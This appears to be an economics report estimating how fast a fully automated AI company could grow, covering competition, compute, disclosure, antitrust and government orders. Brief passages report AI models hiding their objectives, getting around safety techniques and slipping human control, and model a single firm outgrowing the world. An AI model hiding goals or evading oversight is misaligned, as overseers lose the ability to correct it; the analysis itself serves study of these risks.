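A company with better AI than its rival can charge more, but only by as much as the difference is worth. Suppose the rival's AI makes more mistakes, so an hour of its work is worth $45 to an employer instead of $50. If the rival charges $3, the employer gains $42 an hour. The better company has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge no more than $8. Its profit is then $6 an hour, compared with $43 when it had no rival.

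Chatterji and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole companies. An entrepreneur who builds a company out of AI workers will probably face competitors built the same way. Companies would then need full automation to stay in business, much as they need computers today, but it would not by itself make them unusually profitable.

AI developers already compete on price. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released two models at half the previous price, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at 40% less than its predecessor, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication. A month later, the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on a widely used index of AI ability, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for the best models from OpenAI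 and Google.

So far, similar scores have not led to similar revenue. In the latest figures available to You and Bye in August, every specialized AI developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had annualized revenue below $1 billion. The newsletter Interconnects offers an explanation. The best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks, which customers pay well for, but the cost of a task drops sharply once an open-weight model can do it too. On this view, the leader earns most of its profit from work that only its own AI can do.

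This explanation is less encouraging for a fully automated firm. Once AI can do all cognitive work, the leader has no new kinds of it to add, so it would have to profit by doing the same work better, faster or more cheaply than its rivals.

### How long do leads last?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

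Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, using its own index of general ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

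Benchmarks with public questions may make the lag look too short, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached these scores with unreleased models before the public could use a model that good.

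The leader's closest rival is usually another closed developer, and the gap between them is shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. After it lost first place in February 2024, the top model changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In some of these changes, a company replaced its own model.

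The lead can pass between companies even more quickly. On Epoch AI's scores, Google took first place from OpenAI in March 2025 and again in November 2025. OpenAI regained it after 16 days the first time and 23 days the second. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The scores are uncertain by several points, so chance may explain some of the changes.

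Commercial success has also shifted between companies. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's models overtook it. By spring 2026, Anthropic's coding tool had put it ahead of OpenAI in sales to businesses, and OpenAI's coding product was already catching up.

A company that fully automated its cognitive labor today could expect its closest rival to follow within weeks or a few months. Anyone with enough chips could probably do the same within three to ten months using an open-weight model. This assumes the last steps to full automation are no harder to copy than earlier advances.

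### What is a lead worth?

If a company grows by a factor of a each year and its rivals grow by a factor of b, then after t months its size relative to theirs has grown by a factor of (a/b)^(t/12). The table uses a = 10.

| Length of lead | Rivals grow 1.5× a year | Rivals grow 3× a year | Rivals grow 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6× | 1.35× | 1.2× |
| 6 months | 2.6× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
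| 1 year | 6.7× | 3.3× | 2× |
| 2 years | 44× | 11× | 4× |

Suppose the company starts with a quarter of an industry's sales and its rivals grow 3× a year. A three-month lead would raise its share to 31%, making it a somewhat larger competitor. A one-year lead would raise its share to 53%, and a two-year lead would raise it to 79%, enough to dominate the industry.

If the rivals then also start growing 10× a year, the company stays ahead by the same factor. Its revenue may drop as competition pushes prices down, but it keeps the machines and chips it has already bought. The company should therefore turn its extra profit into physical capital while the lead lasts. In the accounting example, a single seller earns $43 billion a year, so a three-month lead is worth about $11 billion. That would be a lot for a startup but is only 4% of Anthropic's $249 billion of money capital.

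### Winning sales from rivals

A company can grow because its whole market grows or because it wins a larger share. Anthropic grew in both ways in 2026. Early in the year, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown 10× a year since it passed $1 billion, compared with 3.4× for OpenAI, and that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-year. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI by then, at least under the two companies' different accounting methods.

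| | Start of 2026 | August 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | $9 billion | $65 billion | 7.2× |
| Anthropic and OpenAI combined | $30 billion | $105 billion | 3.5× |
| Anthropic's share of the total | 30% | 62% | 2.1× |

Anthropic's growth factor is the product of the other two. If its share had stayed at 30%, its revenue would have reached about $32 billion, so roughly $33 billion of the $65 billion came from its larger share. OpenAI's revenue also nearly doubled, which suggests that Anthropic mostly won new spending rather than taking existing spending from OpenAI.

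A company can grow only so far by taking customers from rivals. With 62% of the two companies' combined sales, Anthropic could increase its share by a factor of only 1.6 even if OpenAI lost every customer. If OpenAI's sales are counted the same way as in August, Anthropic's latest share is still 62%, or $81 billion out of about $131 billion, so its growth since August has come from the larger total. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full, as Anthropic counts its own, raises OpenAI's figure to about $70 billion and lowers Anthropic's share to about 54%. A fully automated firm could also win sales from accountants, software companies and manufacturers, which would give it much more room to grow before it reached the same limit.

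### Could the company lengthen its lead?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a developer with little compute can keep up. It can make its own discoveries, copy the leader's methods, or train its models on answers from the leader's model. Answers are fairly easy to collect. A developer can transfer much of a strong model's ability to a smaller one with about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

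The leader could stop this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up sales. If selling the new model would raise monthly revenue from $6 billion to $8 billion, keeping it private for six months would cost $12 billion in revenue. The company would also lose feedback from people using the model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on such feedback.

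Secrecy also doesn't stop rivals from making the same advance themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Chinese open-weight model had similar abilities. Nobody knows whether the Chinese model would have arrived sooner if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

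Sometimes rivals need to know only that something is possible in order to copy it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Even a rival that learned every detail immediately would need time to train its own model. If training takes three months, the leader is at least three months ahead of any rival that starts from scratch.

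Buying up compute is probably a stronger defense. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch AI doubts that clever methods can make up for a gap that large, though training on a better model's answers might let a rival use several times less compute. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so a shortage also slows a rival's search for better methods.

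But the price rises as the company buys more. Suppose it would normally rent 40 units of chips at $1 billion each, but must bid the price up to $1.5 billion to get another 20 that its rivals wanted. It then pays $90 billion for 60 units instead of $40 billion for 40, so the extra units cost $2.5 billion each. If it had already fixed the price of the first 40 in a long-term contract, the extra units would cost only $1.5 billion each. Rivals can protect themselves with the same kind of contract or by designing their own chips, as Google does.

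Patents would do little to protect a lead that lasts only months. The US patent office usually takes about two years to grant one, and it normally publishes the application after 18 months, so rivals can read how the invention works. Their AI engineers could then look for a different method that the patent doesn't cover. A US appeals court also ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor, which is a problem for a fully automated firm. Patents would be more useful for drugs and other products that stay on the market for many years.

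The company could also make it expensive for customers to leave. Suppose a customer spends $5 million a year on AI labor and would have to spend $1 million to move its systems to an equally good rival. Over a two-year contract, the company can charge that customer up to $500,000 (10%) a year more than the rival. If the rival's AI engineers can do the move for $100,000, the premium shrinks to 1%. The company may also have to offer large discounts to win such customers. And in a market that grows 10× a year, what customers buy today will be only a tenth of next year's sales, so rivals can still compete for most of the business.

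### What if AI research speeds itself up?

Better AI could help the leader make the next advance sooner. Anthropic estimated that Claude could lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 but 26% in August, according to an article by 新智元. The website Globaia reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October and found roughly double the pace of progress on well-specified tasks.

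Faster research does not necessarily give the company a longer lead. Suppose it develops AI that doubles the speed of its research, and its rival develops the same AI three months later. In those three months, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in six. Once the rival has the AI, it also makes that progress in three months. The gap in ability is twice as large as before, but the rival is still three months behind.

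The lead grows if the rival can't speed up as much, for example because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. If the rival's research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, then after a year it will be eight months behind. Epoch AI considers this effect an important uncertainty, since developers with more compute can run more of the best AIs on their own research even if the gap in compute stays the same.

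Research also uses chips that could serve customers, so a company that raised research from half to three quarters of its compute would halve the compute it had left to sell. It would earn less during its lead in the hope of making the lead longer, and investors would have to cover the difference.

### Does AGI need an ecosystem?

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes a company whose AI speeds up its own research until the company is far ahead of almost everyone. Critics give two main arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, will come from an ecosystem of companies rather than a single firm.

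First, the leading company would depend on others for money and compute. It would have to keep raising capital, and investors would learn about its plans and could set conditions. Cloud companies and chip manufacturers could do the same. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return within days. The critics take this as evidence that a company's partners can matter more than its formal structure.

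Their second argument is that the developer earns less from sales than the scenario assumes. Businesses need software companies and consultants to fit AI into their work, so the developer has to share the income with them. Competition from rivals less than a year behind also makes it hard to charge anything like a human salary for an AI worker. The developer therefore has to use more of its chips to serve customers, which slows its research. Anthropic's reliance on cloud marketplaces and long-term compute contracts somewhat supports both arguments.

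The best reply is that full automation would remove much of this dependence. A company with millions of AI engineers could do the consultants' work itself, or use its AI to run its own businesses in other industries. Investors also don't have to slow a company down. Those who bought Anthropic's shares accepted very little control, and they profit if it grows faster. Some of the critics accept that these constraints would weaken once AI far exceeded human ability.

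The reply is more convincing for software and consulting than for chips. AI engineers can't quickly replace TSMC's factories, so the AI company would still have to buy chips from TSMC, which also sells to its rivals. TSMC has a good reason to keep several AI companies in business, because a single large customer could push down its prices.

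## How soon would such growth be noticed, and what would follow?

Rivals, customers and suppliers slow a company down by pursuing their own interests. A government can stop it deliberately, even if the company still has plenty of customers, money and chips. Whether that happens in time depends on four events: outsiders see that the company is growing unusually fast, they understand why, they learn who or what is directing it, and someone acts. The order can vary, and a government worried about security can restrict a company without paying any attention to its growth.

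### Seeing the growth

News of Anthropic's growth got out quickly even when the company was private and did not have to publish accounts. On August 15, 2026, less than seven weeks after the second quarter ended on June 30, Lipschultz and Metz reported its revenue from documents for prospective investors. By October 28, four weeks after the third quarter ended, Mowshowitz could cite a Bloomberg figure for that quarter's revenue within 1% of the one Anthropic later published. On October 2, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) described warnings in the company's prospectus, more than three weeks before Anthropic made the document public.

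Such figures are out of date when they appear. A quarter's revenue roughly reflects the company's size in the middle of the quarter, about three months before a report like the one in August. By the time of the report, a company growing 3× a year has sales running at about 1.3 times the reported rate, and one growing 10× a year at about 1.8 times.

Anthropic's figures leaked because it was raising money and had to show investors its accounts. A company that financed itself from profit could share less, but US law would still require some disclosures.

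| What happens | Who finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company finishes a quarter | The public | Within 40 or 45 days, depending on the company |
| An investor acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | The public | Within 5 business days, or later if the investor is passive |
| An investment manager holds at least $100 million of listed US shares | The public | Within 45 days of the end of each quarter |
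| A private company sells new shares under the most common exemption | The public | Within 15 days of the first sale |
| A company buys shares or assets worth more than $133.9 million | The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department | Before the purchase, usually followed by a 30-day wait |

The merger threshold is for 2026. Deals worth up to $535.5 million require a notice only if the companies themselves exceed a certain size, and some purchases are exempt. The agencies keep these notices confidential, so officials may learn of an acquisition well before the public does.

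Suppliers' records would also reveal the growth. A listed US supplier must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, though not always by name. Electricity companies must know about a large data center years before it opens, because they may need to build new lines for it. Texas has special rules for new electricity customers that need 75 megawatts or more, which is about 7% of the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site.

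Building sites are the most visible sign of such growth. An environmental group that photographed xAI's Colossus 1 from the air counted 35 gas turbines, though the company had applied for permits for 15. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how much computing power the largest data centers will have, sometimes long before they are finished.

### Size versus obscurity

A small company attracts much less attention. More than a hundred thousand US companies have yearly revenue of $10 million, and few people would notice if one of them doubled its sales. A company with $10 billion in revenue would be among the 500 largest in the country. Growing from $10 million to $10 billion takes three years even at 10× a year.

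But a company small enough to escape notice has little economic power. If it had $100 million of annual revenue and spent all of it on chips and buildings, it would have only 0.3% of a data center like New Carlisle. Obscurity would also slow its growth, because customers can't buy from a company they have never heard of, and investors won't put in billions without seeing its accounts. Anthropic raised about $118 billion around its listing only after publishing a filing of roughly 300 pages.

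Large amounts of money and hardware are hard to conceal because other people handle them. Every large payment involves a bank and a recipient, and every large chip order takes supply that other buyers wanted. Cargill, a private food company with over $150 billion in yearly revenue, keeps its detailed accounts to itself, but others in its industry know roughly how big it is.

A company with billions of dollars of revenue would probably have a month or two before outsiders noticed that it was growing unusually fast. A much smaller one might have a year or more.

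### Understanding the cause

People can see that a company is doing extremely well and still not know why. Investors have known about the returns of Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund for decades, but the firm has kept most of its trading methods secret. Outsiders might also be unable to explain the growth of an automated company that mainly traded shares or licensed inventions.

An AI developer has a reason to explain its growth, because investors want to know why it should continue. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. If Anthropic automated its remaining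 cognitive work, its investors would know the reason for its growth.

Outsiders might also notice the company's unusually high revenue per employee. Nvidia had about $130 billion of revenue and 36,000 employees in its 2025 financial year, or $3.6 million per employee. A company with $10 billion of revenue and 200 employees would have $50 million per employee, and people would quickly suspect that AI was doing most of the work. The difference would be less obvious if the company employed thousands of people in factories and warehouses.

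Working out how long the growth will last is harder. Mowshowitz mentions several possible reasons for Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter, including a seasonal dip, unpopular models and strict rules on keeping customers' data. It is impossible to tell which is right from revenue figures alone. An automated company's early growth could likewise be mistaken for the effect of a popular product or a price rise. It might take a few months to work out how long an AI developer's growth will last, and it could take years for a company that kept its AI to itself.

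### Learning who or what is in charge

A listed company must disclose who formally controls it. Anthropic states on the first pages of its filing that seven co-founders belong to the company that holds 50.1% of the vote, and that a separate class of shares gives employees votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the details that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the directors.

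Legal control of a company can differ from real control, and the difference may show only in a crisis. Before Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI, outsiders could not have known how weak the board's legal power was when the company's staff and largest partner opposed it.

It would be even harder to tell whether people or AIs were making the decisions. Suppose a chief executive approves 200 proposals a day written by AI managers. The executive is in charge if they understand the proposals and sometimes reject one, but the AIs are in charge if the executive approves everything without time to read it. The signatures look the same in both cases, and a company could move from the first to the second over several months without anyone deciding to.

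The company's own leaders might not notice such growth. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns of models "operating outside of our intended controls" and says it may become less able to measure how well the models share its aims. One reason is that the models have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

Outsiders would learn more if they could watch the company from inside. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is willing to have embedded evaluators, presumably independent experts who work within the company and test its systems. Employees can also raise the alarm, but a fully automated firm would have few of them in its offices. Without inspections, this stage could take years. It might never happen, and governments would then have to decide what to do without knowing who was in charge.

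### Slow responses: antitrust

Antitrust law is the traditional response to a company that becomes too powerful. The table gives the time from dominance to remedy in three major US cases.

| Company | Dominant by | Government sued | Court settled on a remedy | Years from dominance | Years from lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1879 (over 90% of US oil refining) | 1906 | 1911 (breakup) | 32 | 4.5 |
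| Microsoft | 1987 (over 90% of people using PCs at work) | 1998 | 2002 (limits on its conduct) | 15 | 4.5 |
| Google | 2009 (80% of US searches) | 2020 | 2025 (limits on contracts, and data sharing) | 16 | 5 |

The dates of dominance are approximate. The first case was delayed partly because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, until 1890. But each lawsuit also took four and a half to five years. If nothing else limited its growth, a company growing 3× a year would become 140 times as large in four and a half years.

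The outcome can take longer still. A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. Both sides have appealed in the Google case, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

Judges have also become reluctant to break companies up. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticizes a September ruling that let Google keep its advertising technology business, even though the judge had found that Google held an illegal monopoly. US agencies have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

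A more basic difficulty is that being large is legal. In the Standard Oil case, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law bans only unreasonable restraints on trade. A company that won its customers with better and cheaper products, and did not buy its rivals or tie customers to exclusive contracts, might never break that law. Congress could change it, but agreeing on a new law would take time.

Merger review is faster, because a company has to wait for it before completing a purchase. Officials can extend the initial 30-day wait by asking for more information, and a full review often takes about a year. This could slow a company that relied on buying others, but it would not affect one that built its own factories.

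Government lawyers with good AI could prepare a case much faster than they do now. But the company's lawyers would have good AI too, and judges would still need time to hear witnesses and reach a decision.

### Fast responses: government orders

Officials can act much faster when they rely on national security powers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order used export controls to bar every foreign national from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. It covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's employees. To comply, the company had to withdraw both models from all customers, which it did the same day.

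The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a security review. It did so on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

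The order took effect within hours and lasted less than three weeks. Four days before the order, Heath (2026) had argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that US AI policy rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Conner (2026) describes the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a licensing system in practice, under a framework the government has not published. Officials who don't have to write a rule, invite comments and defend it in court can respond in a day, though they are more likely to make mistakes.

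The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed a similar pattern. After Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech.

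The appeals court disagreed in September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, explains that two of the three judges accepted the Pentagon's argument that urgent security concerns justified blacklisting Anthropic immediately. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The dispute is almost ten months old and still in court.

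Neither action stopped Anthropic's growth. Its quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, despite the June order. A similar order would do less harm to a company that sold finished products made by its AI, because its AI would have no outside users to cut off. The government would have to target something else, such as the company's chips, power supply or own use of the AI.

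These cases are evidence of how fast a government can act, but not that growth would prompt it to act. Officials were worried about cyberattacks in one case and military use in the other. Anthropic's warnings to investors are more about its opinions than its size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expects its position on AI safety to bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". But in the same filing, Anthropic acknowledges that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society. Critics of a company growing much faster than Anthropic could easily cite it as an example of such concentration.

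Private companies can respond without legal process. A lender can refuse the next loan, and a chip supplier can commit its output to another buyer. Anthropic tells investors that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. For a company that needs new money and chips every few months, such decisions could slow growth sooner than a lawsuit would.

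### Would anyone want to stop it?

Many people would welcome the growth. Investors bought Anthropic's shares for more than its initial asking price, even though about 94 pages of its filing describe risks, including human extinction. Most US states offer tax breaks to attract data centers. A government that sees AI as a contest with China may want its leading AI company to grow as fast as possible. The June order fits this view, since it cut off foreign users but did not require Anthropic to stop developing models.

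The promised benefits are uneven. A growing automated company would hire builders, electricians and factory workers, but its customers would need fewer office staff. It might also pay little tax while it grew. Since 2025, US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. A company that would otherwise owe $21 billion in federal tax on $100 billion of taxable profit could owe almost nothing if it spent that $100 billion on chips and machines.

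A better reason to expect restraint is that customers would depend on the company. Anthropic objected to the June order partly because it meant recalling a model used by "hundreds of millions of people". If hospitals, banks and government offices ran on one company's AI, switching it off would harm them within hours. The US government rescued large banks in 2008 because it feared that letting them fail would do even more damage.

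How much this protects the company depends on how good its rivals' AI is. In June, Anthropic's customers could use its older models or switch to OpenAI's, so the government could withdraw two models without causing a crisis. If the company's AI were far better than anyone else's, customers would have no good substitute and would lobby hard against any interruption. The company would therefore be hardest to stop when its lead was largest. Stopping it earlier would be easier, but the government would have less evidence that it was dangerous.

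A government could also try to share in the growth. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and Nolan counts possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. A large public stake in an automated company would let officials see its accounts and perhaps give them a say in its decisions, but it would also give them a financial reason to let the company keep growing.

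## How large could the company become when all the limits apply at once?

The model below estimates how much revenue each limit would allow one, three and five years after a company automates all its cognitive labor. The company's projected revenue at each date is the lowest of these figures. The company starts with about $70 billion of annualized revenue, roughly what Anthropic had in the third quarter of 2026. The model leaves out possible government actions.

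### The assumptions

The company can sell AI labor and physical goods. The work people do at computers costs $11 trillion a year at human wages. Employers hand 10% of it to AI within one year, 40% within three years and 70% within five. A seller with no rivals keeps half the value of that work.

The company starts with 10% of the world's AI compute, and world capacity grows 2.5× a year. Revenue per unit of compute stays at its current level because lower prices cancel out the gains from better software.

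The available market for physical goods is the roughly $30 trillion a year that mining, manufacturing, construction and energy add to world output. A cheaper supplier could win 2% of it within one year, 10% within three and 30% within five. The company buys $200 billion of factories in its first year and then doubles them every year. Each dollar of factories produces a dollar of sales a year.

The doubling time comes from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's study of US industry. It counts building delays industry by industry and gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year with plants running day and night, or a doubling time of just over twelve months. The first part finds similar rates in data from other rich countries before counting delays.

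The company starts with $250 billion of capital and needs a dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly sales. Outsiders provide $200 billion in the first year, $400 billion in the second, $800 billion in the third and $1 trillion a year after that. The first year's $200 billion is close to the $183 billion that Anthropic raised in two share sales in 2026. It raised $65 billion from private investors (Fiegerman 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*) and $118 billion around its listing.

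The other assumptions depend on how soon rivals catch up.

| Assumption | Close rivals | One-year lead | Lasting monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until rivals have equally good AI | 3 months | 1 year | No end |
| Share of AI labor's value that the company keeps | 10% | 50% in year one, then 20% | 50% |
| Compute | 20% of the world's total after year one | Half of new compute in year one, then a steady 34% of the total | Half of new compute every year |
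| Yearly profit per dollar of capital | $0.20 | $0.45 in year one, then $0.20 | $0.45 |
| Physical goods | None | Yes, but rivals win half the available customers after year one | Yes, with no automated rivals |

Most of these numbers are guesses. In particular, nobody has good evidence on how fast employers would hand over work to AI that could do all of it.

### Close rivals

With rivals three months behind, the company sells only AI labor. The next three tables show annualized revenue in trillions of dollars.

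| Limit | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.55 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Finance | 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Compute | 0.35 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Physical production | Only data centers, counted under compute | | |
| Rivals | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| **Revenue** | **0.11** | **0.44** | **0.77** |

Competition is the tightest limit throughout the five years. The company could borrow more, buy more chips and find more work, but rivals would hold down the price of that work. Its revenue would grow 11-fold over the period, or 1.6× a year on average.

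That is slow compared with Anthropic's recent growth but fast by historical standards. The company grows more than sixfold in its first three years, a faster average pace than any company in the historical sample sustained between $10 billion and $100 billion. Anthropic's reported revenue forecast for 2028 falls between the model's figures for years one and three, so the assumptions are at least close to what one leading developer expects.

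### A one-year lead

A company that has no competitors for a year can use its profits to enter physical industry before competition eliminates those profits. Its revenue is the lowest limit on revenue from AI labor plus the lowest limit on revenue from goods, unless available financing limits it to less than that sum.

| Limit | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labor: demand | 0.55 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
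| AI labor: compute | 0.60 | 3.7 | 23 |
| AI labor: rivals | No limit | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Goods: demand | 0.60 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Goods: physical production | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Goods: rivals | No limit | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Finance, for both together | 0.56 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| **Revenue** | **0.56** | **1.7** | **4.7** |

The company grows eightfold in the first year and would grow faster if it could raise more money. Once rivals arrive, its growth slows to about 1.7× a year. By the fifth year, two thirds of its revenue comes from goods, and the number of factories it owns matters more than the quality of its AI.

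Compute is nearly the tightest limit on AI labor in the first year. If the company could get only a quarter of the world's new compute instead of half, it could sell at most $0.33 trillion of AI labor. Its total revenue would fall only slightly, from $0.56 trillion to $0.53 trillion, because finance already limits the total.

### A lasting monopoly

If no rival ever matches the company's AI, it keeps half the value of AI labor indefinitely.

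| Limit | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labor: demand | 0.55 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| AI labor: compute | 0.60 | 5.2 | 34 |
| Goods: demand | 0.60 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Goods: physical production | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Rivals | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Finance, for both together | 0.56 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| **Revenue** | **0.56** | **2.6** | **7.1** |

The company would become about a hundred times as large in five years, growing by a factor of 2.5 a year on average. It would be far larger than any company in history, but its revenue would equal only about 6% of today's world output.

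Simply extrapolating recent growth gives much higher revenue. If the company's revenue tripled every year, as You and Bye imagine for the leading developers, it would reach $1.9 trillion after three years and $17 trillion after five. In this model, the company could not sustain that pace even with a permanent monopoly on the best AI, because customers adopt AI too slowly and factories take too long to build.

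### The two assumptions that matter most

The company could plausibly keep anywhere from perhaps 5% to 50% of the value of its AI labor. The other big uncertainty is how fast its factories can multiply. The next table shows how both affect year-five revenue, in trillions of dollars, for the company with a one-year lead.

| Share of value kept after the lead ends | Factories double every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
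|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

This table leaves out the finance limit. A company that kept half the value would earn more to reinvest, and factories that doubled every six months could pay for their own growth.

Moving from one-year to six-month doublings adds only $1.3 trillion of revenue, because the company runs out of customers for its goods. But it raises the value of the factories the company would own in year five from $3.2 trillion to $51 trillion. Less than a tenth of those $51 trillion of factories would be enough to supply its customers, so the rest could be used to build more factories. A company could therefore gain enormous productive capacity that barely shows up in its revenue.

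### Davidson's calculation

The strongest published case for one company outgrowing everyone else also depends on physical capital. Tom Davidson made the case in August 2025, in the appendix to Forethought's note on whether one country could outgrow the world. He concluded that a company outgrowing everyone else was plausible but unlikely.

In his scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It automates AI research before anyone else and makes a burst of progress. It then secures its lead by buying most of the world's AI compute, which it can afford because its demonstrations attract investors or because its software gets more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favorable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. Sabotage would not count as lawful growth, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

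The company would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality. To produce more than half of world output, it would also need machines and buildings. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times world output of $100 trillion. Nobody could buy that much, so the company would have to build capital that makes more capital. It would also have to overtake everyone else before a rival automates AI research too.

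Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine more months without competitors. If that capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than everyone else's $400 trillion. He calls these assumptions generous. In the lasting-monopoly case above, the company's total capital, including cash, passes $1 trillion only toward the end of its second year.

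The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The last column assumes that the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of capital.

| Doubling time at the start | $1 trillion after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion | The same, if growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years | 11 months |
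| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months | 3.7 months |

Davidson bet against the company because he estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all cognitive work. At that rate, the company would gain only $0.7 trillion in nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion and overtake the rest of the world, even if everyone else built nothing in the meantime. If everyone else's capital grew 3% a year, the company would need nine years to overtake them. If their capital grew 40% a year because they were automating too, it would need about 17.

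Buying more machines along the way would help only a little. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a formula for this. If capital K reproduces at a rate g and investors add a fixed amount I each year, then after t years

K(t) = K(0) × e^(gt) + (I / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

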